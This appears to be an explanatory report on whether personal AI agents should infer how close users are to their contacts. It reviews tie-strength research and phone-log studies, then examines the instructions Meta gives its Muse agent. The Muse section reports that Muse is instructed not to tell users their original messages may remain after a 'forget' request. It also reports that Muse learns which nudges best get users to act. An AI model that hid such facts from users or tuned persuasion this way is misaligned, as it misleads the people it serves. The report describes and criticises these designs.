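# Should personal AI agents infer and act on the value of a user's relationships?

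## What does it mean for an agent to judge a relationship?

A personal AI agent is an AI system that has access to a person's accounts and carries out tasks for that person. Besides answering questions as a chatbot does, it can read email, check the calendar, write to people and book a table. The person it works for is its user, and anyone else it has information about is a contact, whether or not they have ever used such a system. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes a typical example. Muse runs on its own computer in Meta's cloud, connects to the apps its user chooses, keeps working after the user closes the app, and asks before it sends an email or buys something. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent*, users can grant permission to read separately from permission to write, and can limit a permission to one task or a set period. Meta also advertises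 that Muse remembers friends' dietary restrictions before it sends dinner invitations.

Even that small service requires the agent to store information about each friend. A contact record is what an agent has stored about one contact and the user's relationship with them. TIME's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026) found that Muse updated such records every hour, including those on people who do not use it. A record may contain facts that somebody stated, such as a friend's nut allergy. But usually nobody has stated whether that friend is close or drifting away, and an agent that reaches a conclusion about this from data is making a relational inference. People who object to these inferences may mean that they are often wrong, or that an agent should not draw them or act on them even when they are right.

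### Sorting messages already ranks people

An agent that manages a mailbox cannot stay entirely neutral about people, because somebody's message has to come first. Even sorting by newest first favours whoever writes most often.

Software ranked people in this way long before agents existed. Gmail's Priority Inbox, which dates from 2010, scored each message by the probability that the user would act on it within a set time, for instance by opening it or replying. *The Learning Behind Gmail Priority Inbox*, by Aberdeen, Pacovsky and Slater, describes a score based on several hundred features. Some were "social features" that measured dealings between sender and recipient, such as the share of a sender's mail that the recipient reads. The system multiplied each feature by a weight learned from all users, added a correction learned from the individual user, and converted the total *s* into a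 probability with the formula *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)).

The system learned who mattered from what people did with their mail, so nobody had to tell it. It needed to learn this separately for each user. Aberdeen and his colleagues tested it on about 160,000 messages that users had marked as important or unimportant. With the same weights for everyone, the system misjudged 45% of these messages. Personal weights lowered the error rate to 38%, and also using a personal threshold for "important" lowered it to 31%. This was a hard sample, because people mostly mark a message when the software has misjudged it. On its own measure, the system was right about 80% of the time. It counted only actions within a window of some days, so it learned nothing from a message that the user opened after that, however long and warm the reply.

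Newer products rank people more openly. Google's *Gmail is entering the Gemini era* describes an AI Inbox that identifies a user's "VIPs" from how often the user emails them, the contacts list, and relationships it infers from message text. Apple's Reduce Interruptions setting uses the content of notifications to select which ones may interrupt the user, but any rule the user has set takes precedence.

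When people decide for themselves whether to respond, they rely heavily on who is contacting them. Grandhi, Laws and colleagues (2008), in *The Importance of "who" and "what" in Interruption Management*, gave students and office workers phones that showed a short questionnaire after every incoming call. The 38 participants whose data the researchers used deliberately answered or ignored 951 calls. They reported that the caller, their own state of mind or their surroundings had some influence on 834 of these decisions. The caller influenced 87.4% of the 834, surroundings 43% and state of mind 34.9%. In about half of the 834, the caller was the only one of the three to influence the decision.

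This was a small study based on self-reported reasons. Participants cited closeness to the caller as a reason for answering about a quarter of the calls from people they could identify, and expecting the call as a reason for answering 42%. So "who is calling" covers a good deal besides affection. For example, someone might answer a call from a plumber who had promised to ring at four.

The judgement an agent cannot avoid is therefore fairly narrow. It must decide whose message deserves attention now, and it can do that with very little idea of how much the user cares about anyone. So the need to sort mail is a poor argument for letting an agent assess friendships.

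### Tie strength, and what the data contain

The sociologists' term for closeness is tie strength. Granovetter (1973), in *The Strength of Weak Ties*, defined it as a "probably linear" combination of four things: the time two people spend on each other, the emotional intensity of the relationship, its intimacy (by which he meant mutual confiding), and the services each does for the other. Written out, that would be

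strength = *a* × time + *b* × intensity + *c* × intimacy + *d* × services,

except that Granovetter left the weights *a* to *d* for later research. He also assumed, to keep things simple, that ties are positive and that they are equally strong from both sides. A weak tie is one that scores low, such as the tie with an acquaintance.

The paper became famous for its argument that weak ties carry new information. If Anna is close to both Ben and Carla, then Ben and Carla will probably meet, so strong ties tend to form clusters in which everyone knows everyone and hears the same news. The only tie between two clusters will almost always be weak. Granovetter supported this with interviews in a Boston suburb, where 54 people had found a new job through a contact. Only 16.7% of them had been seeing that contact at least twice a week, while 27.8% had been seeing the contact, often an old college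 friend or a former colleague, once a year or less. Most of anybody's ties are weak, so most job tips would come through weak ties even if such ties had no special advantage. Granovetter reports this objection in a footnote and replies that close friends try harder to help, which ought to make up for their smaller number, but he had no baseline figures to settle the question. Either way, a person can be very useful to someone without being close to them.

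Tie strength can be estimated only indirectly, and researchers with phone or email data have typically used the number of contacts or their total duration as a stand-in (Ureña-Carrion, Saramäki and Kivelä, 2020, *Going beyond communication intensity for estimating tie strengths in social networks*). Those figures are metadata, which is data about a communication, such as who took part, when, how often and for how long. Content is what the people said, wrote or showed each other. Metadata can contain very little detail. In *Interaction data from the Copenhagen Networks Study*, for which researchers handed out smartphones, the call logs list only the time, caller, recipient and length in seconds of each call, and the text message logs list the same details except length.

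*Machine Learning Against Terrorism*, a paper on mass surveillance, argues that metadata is less harmless than its reputation suggests, because software good at finding patterns can recover sensitive facts from it. For judging closeness, though, metadata bears directly on only one of Granovetter's four elements, time, and then only on time spent on a device. Content can add some of the confiding and the favours, but an evening that a couple spends on the sofa appears in neither. A personal agent with access to a mailbox usually has both metadata and content, whereas a phone company's call records contain only metadata.

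### Four inferences and six uses

"Judging a relationship" can mean several things, some much more ambitious than others. The least ambitious is identifying who someone is to the user, such as their mother, landlord or dentist. This has a factual answer, and the user can correct a mistake in one word, but it can be difficult to work out from metadata alone. *Link-centric analysis of variation by demographics in mobile phone communication patterns* tests whether software can use calling and texting patterns to distinguish likely couples from other pairs, such as parents and children. The "couple" label is itself a guess, because the researchers inferred it from the two people's ages and sexes.

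Closeness is a matter of degree, and two people may sincerely disagree about how close they are. Judging how a relationship is changing is even harder. An agent needs records from at least two periods and an explanation of the difference between them, because two people can message each other less after a quarrel or after moving in together. The most ambitious inference is about relationship value, meaning how much a relationship matters and in what way. Philosophers disagree about what that value consists in, and logs don't record it directly.

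An agent can put what it has inferred to six kinds of use, listed here roughly in order of how much harm a mistake can do:

1. Finding facts on request. Google's example is a user who asks which plumber quoted for the bathroom last year.
2. Ordering messages, so that some people's appear above others'.
3. Reminding the user of a birthday, an unanswered letter, or a friend who has not been in touch since spring.
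4. Drafting. Google's example here is an aunt who asks whether to bring cake instead of pie, and a suggested reply in the user's own tone that the user can change before sending.
5. Screening people out, by holding back their calls or messages.
6. Advising the user on a relationship or acting to change it, for instance by suggesting that the user see less of someone.

An agent that picks the wrong plumber wastes a few seconds of the user's time. A clumsy draft can hurt somebody, but the user has a chance to catch it. Screening errors are harder to catch because the user never sees the message, and the contact may take the silence for an answer. The participants in the phone study were happy with 97% of the calls they had chosen to ignore and unhappy with 52% of those they had missed by accident. Grandhi and colleagues took this as a sign that people may prefer to judge each call themselves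 rather than have an agent filter them. That goes a little beyond their data, since no agent was involved and the accidental misses were usually due to a silenced ringer or a ring that nobody heard. But a user whose agent wrongly blocks a call is in much the same position.

How much an agent claims to know about a relationship is separate from how much it does with that knowledge, so an agent that claims to know little can still act recklessly. It could advise its user to let a friendship go because the two friends are exchanging fewer messages, without any view about what the friendship was worth. It could mute a stranger on even less evidence.

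### One user and five contacts

The table illustrates the differences with an invented user who lives with her partner. It shows one month of her communication records for five contacts and her own ranking of their importance.

| Contact | Messages and calls | Call minutes | Her own order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | 400 | 20 | 4 |
| Former partner, about a shared flat | 90 | 5 | 5 |
| Current partner, who lives with her | 34 | 8 | 1 |
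| Mother | 4 | 160 | 2 |
| Old friend, silent for 14 months | 0 | 0 | 3 |

An agent that counted messages and calls would put the manager first and the former partner second. One that added up call minutes would put the mother first and the manager second. Of the ten possible pairs among the five people, the first ranking matches the user's order on four and the second on six, while random guessing would average five. The example is deliberately awkward, so these scores don't estimate how well agents do with real people. But it does show that two reasonable measures of the same month can put different people first, neither of them the person the user ranks first.

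The mistakes have different causes. The current partner ranks low because the couple talk at home and sent the 34 messages only when they were apart. The manager ranks high because work produces messages. The user and the former partner have plenty of contact but perhaps no warmth, and Granovetter set aside ties of this sort when he assumed that ties are positive.

Reading the messages would help in some of these cases. A few messages about the flat would explain the former partner's 90, and the manager's would turn out to be about work. The old friend has no messages from this month to read. Fourteen months of silence might follow a quarrel, or it might be normal between two people who have known each other for decades and pick up where they left off. The message count is zero either way. Older messages could help show which explanation is right, but if they don't, the agent has to ask the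 user.

Suppose she tells the agent how she ranks these people. The agent would no longer need to make the most ambitious of the four inferences, but it still couldn't use the ranking alone to sort tomorrow's mail. If her former partner writes that the insurance on the flat runs out on Friday, that message should come above a holiday photograph from her mother, and a question from her manager about a meeting in ten minutes should come above both. An agent that ranked messages by sender and muted whoever came last would hide the former partner's warning, and the insurance would lapse.

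## How well does communication metadata show who is close to whom?

Counting messages and adding up call minutes are crude ways to estimate closeness. Researchers have tried more careful methods, such as giving older messages less weight, measuring how contact is spread over days and weeks, or examining two people's mutual friends instead of their communication with each other.

To test any of these, a researcher needs to know how close the people really are. No instrument measures that, so researchers either ask people about their relationships or use a proxy, something expected to go along with closeness, such as having friends in common. A good result against a proxy is limited evidence, because a score could predict mutual friends very well and still have little to do with how close someone would say they are to their brother.

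### Counting, and letting old contact fade

The simplest rule treats a tie as strong once two people have exchanged some minimum number of messages. Gilbert (2012), in *Predicting Tie Strength in a New Medium*, estimated that such a rule correctly separates strong ties from weak ones at most 61% of the time, against a baseline of 52%. If the baseline comes from always guessing the more common answer, counting messages classifies nine more ties per hundred correctly than that guess would. Gilbert reports nearly 90% accuracy on the same task for models that use dozens of facts about each pair.

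Google researchers had already tried to improve on the plain count. Roth, Ben-David and colleagues (2010), in *Suggesting Friends Using the Implicit Social Graph*, describe a score called Interactions Rank, which Gmail used when it suggested further recipients for an email. They wanted frequent contact to raise the score, recent contact to matter more than old contact, and emails the user sent to count for more than emails the user received. Otherwise a persistent spammer would look like a close friend. In slightly simplified notation, the score is

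IR = *w* × Σ_sent (1/2)^(*a*/*h*) + Σ_received (1/2)^(*a*/*h*),

where *a* is the age of each email, *h* is the half-life (the time in which an email loses half its weight) and *w* is the extra weight for sent mail. Suppose *h* is 30 days and *w* is 2. An email the user sent today adds 2 points and one received today adds 1. One sent 60 days ago adds 2 × 1/4 = 0.5, and one received 90 days ago adds 1/8. These four emails together give a score of 3.625.

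The designers choose the half-life, and for some contacts that choice largely determines the score. With a half-life of a month, an email the user sent an old friend 14 months ago now adds 2 × (1/2)^14, or about 0.0001. It would take about 8,000 such emails to equal one that arrived this morning. With a half-life of a year, the same email would add about 0.9. A mailbox doesn't show which half-life matches the rate at which a friendship fades, if friendships fade at a steady rate at all.

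Roth and colleagues tested Interactions Rank on 10,000 real emails with 3 to 25 recipients. They showed the software a few of the recipients and checked whether it could name the rest. They didn't compare the score with anyone's opinion of their friends. The best versions combined the score with a record of which contacts had appeared together on earlier emails. A version that always proposed the user's highest-ranked contacts did much worse, so knowing who ranked highest overall was not much help even for filling in the "To" line.

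They chose this test on purpose, because surveys of closeness reach few people, and only those willing to answer. But a recipient list shows who belongs on the same email. The members of a residents' committee who cannot stand each other belong on the same email too. (Google Buzz, a social network from the same year, used email frequency for the riskier purpose of choosing whom new users would follow.)

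### Mutual friends

Granovetter's argument about Anna, Ben and Carla suggests a different approach. If strong ties form clusters, two people who share many contacts are probably close, and one could work that out without counting a single message between them. Onnela, Saramäki and colleagues (2007), in *Structure and tie strengths in mobile communication networks*, measured this with neighbourhood overlap:

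*O_ij* = *n_ij* / ((*k_i* − 1) + (*k_j* − 1) − *n_ij*).

Here *k_i* and *k_j* are the numbers of contacts that persons *i* and *j* have, and *n_ij* is the number they share. The formula subtracts 1 from both *k_i* and *k_j* because the two people are on each other's lists, and it subtracts *n_ij* to avoid counting the shared contacts twice. If Anna has 10 contacts, Ben has 8 and they share 4, the overlap is 4 / (9 + 7 − 4) = 4/12, or about 0.33. The overlap is 0 if two people share no contacts and 1 if they share all their other contacts.

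In the call records of millions of mobile phone users, Onnela and colleagues found that people who spent more time talking to each other tended to share a larger proportion of their contacts. Deleting the weakest ties first eventually broke the network into disconnected pieces, but deleting the strongest ties first did not. These results match Granovetter's theory and are good evidence that call time and mutual contacts reflect something in common. That may not be closeness, however, since both measures came from the same phone logs.

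Newer work uses the shape of the network and nothing else. Oettershagen and Sarpe (2026), in *ESPRESSO*, turn Granovetter's expectation that Ben and Carla will meet into a principle. Their method gives every tie a probability *p* of being strong:

*p* = σ((α − λ*c*)/γ).

σ is the formula Gmail's Priority Inbox used to turn a total into a probability, and *c* measures how badly the tie would violate the principle. If Ben and Carla are strangers, Anna's tie to Carla adds its own probability to *c* for her tie to Ben, which lowers *p* for the tie to Ben. The other three letters are settings: α rewards strong ties, λ penalises violations, and γ keeps the probabilities away from 0 and 1 when the evidence is mixed.

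Oettershagen and Sarpe tried this on a well-known record of a karate club with 34 members and 78 ties. Their scores had a Kendall correlation of 0.244 with how often the members interacted, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order. An earlier method reached 0.092 and gave 70 of the 78 ties the same score. This is an improvement, but 0.244 is still a weak match, and interaction counts are themselves a rough proxy for closeness. Oettershagen and Sarpe warn that their score, *p*, is structural and shouldn't be read as a calibrated probability that a tie is strong.

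Overlap can also understate how close a user is to a spouse. A user may share thirty contacts with a colleague because they work in the same office, and far fewer with a spouse. But the spouse is unusual in knowing people from every part of the user's life. *Romantic Partnerships and the Dispersion of Social Ties* (Backstrom and Kleinberg, 2014) measures this with a quantity called dispersion. The dispersion between a user and a friend is the number of pairs of their mutual friends who are not linked to each other and share no contact within the user's network apart from the user and the friend.

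Suppose the user and her husband have four mutual friends: her cousin, a neighbour, a colleague and someone from school, who have no other connection to each other. Four people form six pairs, and all six count, so the dispersion is 6. She also has four mutual friends with a colleague, but those four all know each other from work, so the dispersion is 0.

Backstrom and Kleinberg tested this on about 1.3 million Facebook users who had named a partner on their profile. Ranking a user's friends by the number of mutual friends put the partner first for about a quarter of users. A refined version of dispersion did so for about half of users, and for about 60% of those who were married. That is impressive given that each user had at least 50 friends, but finding a partner is a much narrower task than measuring closeness, because the user has already declared that one of these friends is their partner.

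A personal agent can measure dispersion more easily than overlap. Overlap requires all of Anna's and Ben's contacts, which a phone company or social network has but an agent with access only to Anna's accounts doesn't. Dispersion requires only the links among Anna's own contacts, and group chats and shared email threads would reveal some of those. Roth and colleagues used only one user's mail at a time so that the software wouldn't expose connections between contacts that the user hadn't known about.

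### The timing of contact

Suppose a user has had twelve calls with a plumber and twelve with her sister. All the plumber's calls fell on two consecutive days, after a pipe burst. Her sister rang every Sunday for twelve weeks. A count treats these two people alike, but timing features separate them easily:

| Feature | Plumber | Sister |
|---|---|---|
| Number of calls | 12 | 12 |
| Days with a call | 2 | 12 |
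| Bursts (runs of calls at most 26 hours apart) | 1 | 12 |
| Days from first call to last | 1 | 77 |

Another feature, burstiness, measures how regular the contact is. It is defined as *B* = (*s* − *m*)/(*s* + *m*), where *m* is the average gap between calls and *s* is the standard deviation of the gaps. *B* is −1 for perfectly regular calls like the sister's, about 0 for calls at random times, and close to 1 when short flurries of calls alternate with long silences.

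Ureña-Carrion, Saramäki and Kivelä (2020), in *Estimating tie strength in social networks using temporal communication data*, compared features like these on four months of call records from a European phone company, covering 26.4 million ties between 6.5 million subscribers. They couldn't ask the subscribers about their friends, so they tested how well each feature predicted whether a tie had high or low neighbourhood overlap, the share of contacts that the two people have in common. Four features consistently predicted overlap better than the number of calls: the number of days with a call, the number of hours with a call, the number of bursts of calls, and the time from first call to last. Total call time did worse than the number of calls on average. Overlap tended to be high for ties with many calls on weekend afternoons and low for ties with many late-night calls.

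The paper recommends the number of days with contact if only one measure is used. This measure had about two thirds of the predictive power of all the features combined. But even the full set reached at most 0.45 on the Matthews correlation coefficient, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect prediction.

The plumber example supports the recommendation, but the recommendation is evidence about closeness only if overlap in contacts is a fair stand-in for it. People who share an office are in touch on most working days and have dozens of contacts in common, so a feature that predicts overlap well could just be good at finding coworkers. Ureña-Carrion and colleagues repeated the analysis on four smaller datasets, including Enron emails and Facebook posts, but they had chosen those datasets partly because ties with more messages already showed more overlap. The repeat therefore compares the features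 fairly but can't test whether overlap reflects closeness.

### Being in the same place

Phones also record who is nearby. Eagle, Pentland and Lazer (2009), in *Inferring friendship network structure by using mobile phone data*, followed 94 people at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for nine months. The participants' phones logged calls and used Bluetooth to detect each other at close range, and the participants separately reported who their friends were. The researchers could identify 95% of the friendships from the phone data alone. Friends differed from colleagues in when and where they were together, and a weekend evening together off campus was a much stronger sign of friendship than an afternoon together in the lab.

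This is probably the most encouraging result in the field, and it was checked against the participants' own reports. But everyone studied or worked at one university, where it was easy to tell work from leisure by time and place. The method found 95% of friendships, but that figure doesn't measure how many pairs of colleagues it would mislabel as friends.

Proximity looks much less useful without the time and the place. In *Preferentiality and bandwidth drive tie activity in online and offline ego networks*, Adel, Bhuria and colleagues (2026) compared 28 collections of data on how people divide their contact among the people they know. In online messages, some people spread their contact evenly and others concentrated it on a few favourites. Sensors that detect close face-to-face contact showed fairly similar variation. But in Wi-Fi, Bluetooth or radio-tag records of who had merely been in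 the same area, nearly everyone had the same very uneven pattern. Adel and colleagues conclude that such records are a poor proxy for social ties. They measured strength by counting events and asked nobody about closeness, so their result is about whether one kind of record resembles another. It fits the everyday fact that people sit for years beside colleagues they hardly talk to. *ComBodied Agents* (2026), a paper on AI agents that use data from bodies and surroundings, also warns that being near someone need not mean meaningful contact, and that less communication need not mean a worsening relationship.

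### Asking people about their own relationships

The most cited test against people's own ratings is *Predicting Tie Strength With Social Media* (Gilbert and Karahalios, 2009). In a lab, 35 University of Illinois students and staff used sliders to answer five questions about a random selection of their Facebook friends. The most general question was "How strong is your relationship with this person?" The participants rated 2,184 friendships, while a script collected 74 facts about each one, such as the days since the last message, the number of mutual friends, and the difference in education.

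Gilbert and Karahalios's model is much like Granovetter's "probably linear" formula, but with the missing weights estimated from data. It multiplies each fact by its weight and adds up the results, along with terms for combinations of facts. It also uses the estimated strength of the ties to mutual friends. Since those estimates depend on each other, the software starts with every tie at zero and recalculates until the numbers settle, which took nine rounds. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model's estimate differed from the participant's answer by 0.10 on average. When Gilbert and Karahalios split the scale at the mean into strong and weak ties, the model classified 87.2% of friendships correctly. Facts related to intimacy contributed most, at about a third of the model's predictive power.

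There are two reasons not to expect 87% accuracy from an agent that sees only metadata. First, the model also used the content of people's messages, counting words related to family, health or affection, and details from their profiles. Second, Gilbert and Karahalios measured its accuracy on the same friendships they had used to fit its weights. They argue that a separate test was unnecessary because the model is simple and nobody tuned the cut-off. But the model has dozens of weights and was fitted to data from only 35 people, so it could well be less accurate for anyone else.

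Logs alone seem to do worse. In *You Never Call, You Never Write*, Wiese and colleagues (2015) tested whether researchers could treat call and text logs as a direct measure of closeness, using logs from 36 people and the participants' own information about their relationships. Frequent or long communication usually did indicate a strong tie, probably because people rarely spend hours on the phone with someone they don't care about. But the logs produced many errors in separating strong ties from weak ones, likely because people have many reasons for not phoning someone they love. Follow-up interviews pointed to problems that Wiese and colleagues call fundamental.

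Kqiku and Reinhardt (2023), in *Lengthy Early Morning Instant Messages Reveal More Than You Think*, asked 25 participants to label each contact as family, friend, colleague or acquaintance, which is easier to state than closeness. An app had first logged the metadata of their calls, texts and emails for about four weeks, and of instant messages for 15 of them. On average, it logged 59 calls and messages per family member, 25 per friend, and 7 per colleague or acquaintance. For the 15 people with instant messages, software sorted contacts into the four categories with an F-measure of 79.4%, a score that combines the share of, say, "friend" labels that are right with the share of friends the software finds. It scored 89.6% when it only had to tell family from everyone else.

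These figures probably overstate the software's accuracy. The data contained 684 acquaintances but only 249 family members, 266 colleagues and 285 friends, so Kqiku and Reinhardt added artificial contacts, each a blend of similar real ones, to make the groups equal in size. Because they did this before splitting the data for training and testing, about 46% of the test contacts were artificial, and some were blends of contacts used in training. Results also varied a lot with the sample. Without instant messages, the F-measure was 78.1% for the 15 participants and only 67.7% for all 25. In *Analyzing the Influence of Instant Messaging on User Relationship Estimation* (2016), Dwarakanath, Charrier and colleagues had averaged 66.3% on four similar categories, with logs from only eight people. Even a correct label may mislead about closeness, since "family" includes both a sister someone rings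 every Sunday and a brother they haven't forgiven.

Larger surveys have examined slightly different questions. *Growing Closer on Facebook* (Burke and Kraut, 2014) combined Facebook's logs with repeated surveys in which 3,649 users reported on 26,134 friends. Communication on the site was associated with changes in how close people said they were, even after accounting for their contact in person, by phone and by email. This supports using logs to detect change, though an agent can't infer from an association across thousands of friendships what has happened in one. *Measuring social integration and tie strength with smartphone and survey data* (Dissing, Lakon and colleagues, 2018) found that, among 737 students, those who reported more social contact also called and texted more. Because it compared totals for each student, it could not show which friend was close to whom.

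Dissing and colleagues add that there is no gold standard for measuring social relations, and people's own ratings are an imperfect measure. *The meaning of closeness to women and/or LGBTQ+ physicists* (2026) reviews earlier research in which people defined closeness through self-disclosure, support or shared interests, and women were more likely than men to mention self-disclosure and support. Two users who each rate a friend at 0.8 may therefore be rating different things. The friend might also give a different number, and most of these studies asked only one person in each relationship. Still, an agent works for one user, and no one knows better than that user how they see a relationship.

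| Study | Data | What the researchers checked it against |
|---|---|---|
| Gilbert and Karahalios | Facebook activity and profiles, 35 people | Own ratings of closeness |
| Wiese and colleagues | Calls and texts, 36 people | Own information about relationships |
| Dwarakanath and colleagues | Chats, calls and texts, 8 people | Own labels |
| Kqiku and Reinhardt | Calls, texts, emails and chats, 25 people | Own labels, for role only |
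| Eagle and colleagues | Calls and proximity, 94 people | Own reports of friendship |
| Burke and Kraut | Facebook logs, 3,649 people | Own reports of closeness |
| Backstrom and Kleinberg | Facebook friendships, 1.3 million people | Partner named on the profile |
| Dissing and colleagues | Calls and texts, 737 people | Own reports of total contact |
| Roth and colleagues | 10,000 emails | Proxy: the emails' actual recipients |
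| Onnela and colleagues | Calls, millions of people | Proxy: neighbourhood overlap |
| Ureña-Carrion and colleagues | Calls, 6.5 million people | Proxy: neighbourhood overlap |
| Oettershagen and Sarpe | Ties in a club of 34 people | Proxy: interaction counts |

Of the studies in the table where researchers asked people about individual relationships, all but the Facebook ones had fewer than a hundred participants, mostly around universities. Researchers with data on millions of people had to use a proxy for closeness.

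### The five contacts again

The invented user from the previous section makes it possible to see how particular errors arise. Spearman's rank correlation compares her own order with the order a measure produces. For each contact, take the difference *d* between the two ranks and square it. Then

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)),

where *n* is the number of contacts. Identical orders give 1 and opposite orders give −1.

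| Contact | Her order | By number of messages and calls | *d*² | By call minutes | *d*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current partner | 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Mother | 2 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Old friend | 3 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Manager | 4 | 1 | 9 | 2 | 4 |
| Former partner | 5 | 2 | 9 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | | | 30 | | 14 |

With five contacts, *n*(*n*² − 1) is 5 × 24 = 120. Ranking by number of contacts therefore gives 1 − 180/120 = −0.5, and ranking by call minutes gives 1 − 84/120 = 0.3. The second figure is positive but unimpressive, since a random order would have about a one in three chance of doing at least as well (41 of the 120 possible orders of five people).

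Most of the count's errors come from the manager and the former partner. Without them, it ranks the other three people in the same order as the user does. An agent could remove much of the work traffic by leaving out the work account, but this would fail for a manager who is also a friend. Participants in Kqiku and Reinhardt's study could leave out their work accounts, which may partly explain the low average for colleagues.

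Conflict is harder to detect. The user and her former partner will still have mutual friends, so overlap and dispersion could both keep the former partner near the top of the ranking for years. People can also be angry with someone they are still close to. Gilbert and Karahalios' model predicted a tie strength of 0.28 between one participant and a former neighbour whose child she used to babysit, but the participant wrote, "I'm pissed off at her right now, but it's still 0.8."

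That error also arose because the two women usually communicated through the Facebook account of the neighbour's three-year-old son. The model gave 0.47 to a friend whom another participant rated at 0.96, because the two kept in touch by phone, email and instant message and rarely used Facebook. A personal agent with access to several accounts would catch more of this contact than a model confined to one site, but it would still miss a mother's calls to the landline.

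Adding more communication channels doesn't help with dormant friendships. One participant had barely spoken to a former boyfriend in about six years but rated the tie at 0.6, partly because she hoped they would become close again. The model predicted 0.11. Gilbert and Karahalios doubted whether a model should ever predict a case like this. The invented user's old friend is in the same position, and any measure built on one month's contact will rank the friend last.

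Cohabitation is the easiest problem to fix. In their survey of social contact, Dissing and colleagues put anyone who lived with the student in the top category without asking how often the two were in touch. An agent could do the same after asking the user one question about who lives in the home. If it then placed the current partner first and left everyone else in order of call minutes, the sum of squared differences would fall from 14 to 6 and the correlation would rise from 0.3 to 0.7. The old friend would account for 4 of the remaining 6.

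## What do today's personal agents record about the people in a user's life, and how often are they wrong?

In the phone log studies, researchers represented each relationship as a number, which they could check against a person's own rating. Agents now on sale also read what people write to each other, and they can store their conclusions as sentences, such as "old friend, seems hurt about the wedding". Much less research exists on how often those sentences are right. Outsiders know about them mostly from company documents and the instructions companies give their agents.

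### Muse's page for each person

Muse is unusually well documented, because Meta lets users open the files that hold its instructions and notes. Karan Joshi, an AI safety researcher, extracted the instructions and shared them with WIRED, and TIME did its own analysis. Both magazines published in early October 2026. A Meta spokesperson did not dispute TIME's findings.

Tech Times UK's *Meta's Muse AI Has a 'Page' for Everyone in Your Life* (2026) summarises WIRED's finding that Meta instructs Muse to keep a page for every person in the user's life, including relatives, partners, friends, colleagues and even people the user only follows. A page may start almost empty, and Muse adds to it under six headings. The table uses those headings for invented entries about the former partner of the invented user from the earlier sections.

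| Heading | Possible entry about the former partner | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Works nights at a hospital; birthday on 3 May | Messages state it |
| History | Bought a flat with the user; separated last spring | Messages state it |
| The relationship | Distant and practical, some tension over money | Muse infers it |
| In common | The flat; three mutual friends | Partly stated, partly counted |
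| Open Threads | The insurance on the flat runs out on Friday | A message states it |
| Strengthening | Thank them for dealing with the insurer | Muse infers it, as advice |

Muse can fill in four of these headings mostly by reading carefully, and an error there, such as a wrong birthday, is a factual mistake. "The relationship" is harder to fill in, because Meta wants Muse to note how close the two people are, what the relationship is built on, how they act with each other and what the relationship appears to need. Even someone who had known both people for years might find that last item hard to judge.

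The "Strengthening" entry is for ways to improve the relationship, such as conversation starters, dates to remember and offers of support. If the user doesn't want to improve the relationship, the entry should be blank.

TIME found that the pages also cover how people met, their disputes, and "tensions and alliances" within the user's social group. An alliance may well be between two of the user's contacts, in which case Muse would be inferring things about a relationship the user has no part in, from whatever traces of it reach the user's accounts.

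Meta's one rule that bears directly on accuracy is that Muse should rely only on the evidence it has and treat an invented detail as worse than a blank page. This is sensible because language models tend to fill gaps with plausible fiction, but it doesn't prevent misreading. Suppose two sisters have insulted each other affectionately since childhood, and one of them texts, "You're useless, see you Sunday." An agent that records tension between them is wrong, even though it has invented nothing and based its record on a real message.

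These reports are strong evidence of what Meta designed Muse to do but much weaker evidence of what its pages contain, because a model can follow an instruction badly or skip it. Neither the instructions nor Meta's replies to TIME show how much a typical page contains, or how much of it the person described would recognise.

According to TIME, Muse also tries to infer goals that its user has "not said out loud", analyses the day's conversations every night, and learns which prompts get the user to act. One example in the instructions reads, "This user responds better to short nudges after 10 PM." An agent with records on both the user and the people in their life could work out which friend to suggest ringing and when the user is most likely to follow the suggestion.

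Meta instructs Muse agents to share some lessons outside the individual user's files, such as when nudges persuade best, after removing names and other identifying details. Meta told TIME that it uses these lessons to improve the product as a whole and does not pass them directly from one user's Muse to another's. A lesson such as "reminders about parents work best on Sunday evenings" would still come from people's dealings with their parents, even though it identifies nobody.

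TIME put the number of Muse users at 4 million in October, and Meta's *Meet Muse* (2026) announces a launch in the European Union. The number of people with a page must be much larger than the number of users. If each user had pages on 50 people, Muse would keep 200 million pages, many of them different users' pages about the same person.

### Meta's replies

Meta's defence is that the user stays in control. The spokesperson told TIME that Muse remembers "information about others that you choose to share". That fits a user who mentions a friend's allergy in a chat, but it hardly fits one who connects a mailbox. That one choice covers thousands of messages that other people wrote over many years, and hardly anyone will have reread them first.

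A better argument is that users can browse the files and export a copy. David Singleton of Meta Superintelligence Labs has written that Meta wants people to be able to see what Muse writes while it works. Without this access, Joshi and TIME would have had far less to examine. But TIME doubts that most users know the files exist. Contacts don't have the same access, so one who wanted to read the page about them would have to ask the user to open it.

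Meta states that Muse doesn't share conversations, or the data stored on its cloud computer, with the company's ad systems. But Axios reported that Meta can use people's queries to train its AI models unless they turn this off. Someone who asks Muse how to apologise to a friend for missing a funeral may therefore be giving Meta training material about that friend.

The controls on Muse's actions are fairly strict. A second system, Sentinel, must approve anything Muse sends to the internet, and it asks the user when necessary. Meta's executives told Axios they were aware that people who must approve every small step may start approving without reading. But Sentinel checks what leaves the machine, and writing "seems resentful of her brother" on a page sends nothing, so it would presumably need no approval.

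Users can also tell Muse to forget something. TIME found that this doesn't necessarily erase the message in which the user shared it, and that Meta instructs Muse not to tell users that their original messages "may remain visible in the chat". A user may therefore think that one request has deleted both Muse's note and the original message. If a later hourly update went back to that message, Muse could write the same note again. TIME's findings don't show whether Meta has prevented this.

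Meta has promised an encrypted version of Muse for later in 2026, with a key that only the user holds, so Meta couldn't read the data. This would protect contacts against misuse by the company and some kinds of breach. Wilkins (2026), in *Meta's Muse Is Spying on All Your Friends and Family*, relays a 404 Media report that Meta's engineers found a serious flaw shortly before launch that could have let users reach the database beneath the service. Meta fixed it in time, and Wilkins adds that it isn't clear whether the database held the files on friends and family. Encryption would not change the content of the pages or correct their mistakes.

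### How Google's Personal Intelligence finds its answers

Google released a test version of Personal Intelligence in January 2026. *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026) describes a system that looks up personal data when the user asks for something, but doesn't describe a page kept on each contact. The user chooses which Google services to connect, such as Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search, and all connections are off by default.

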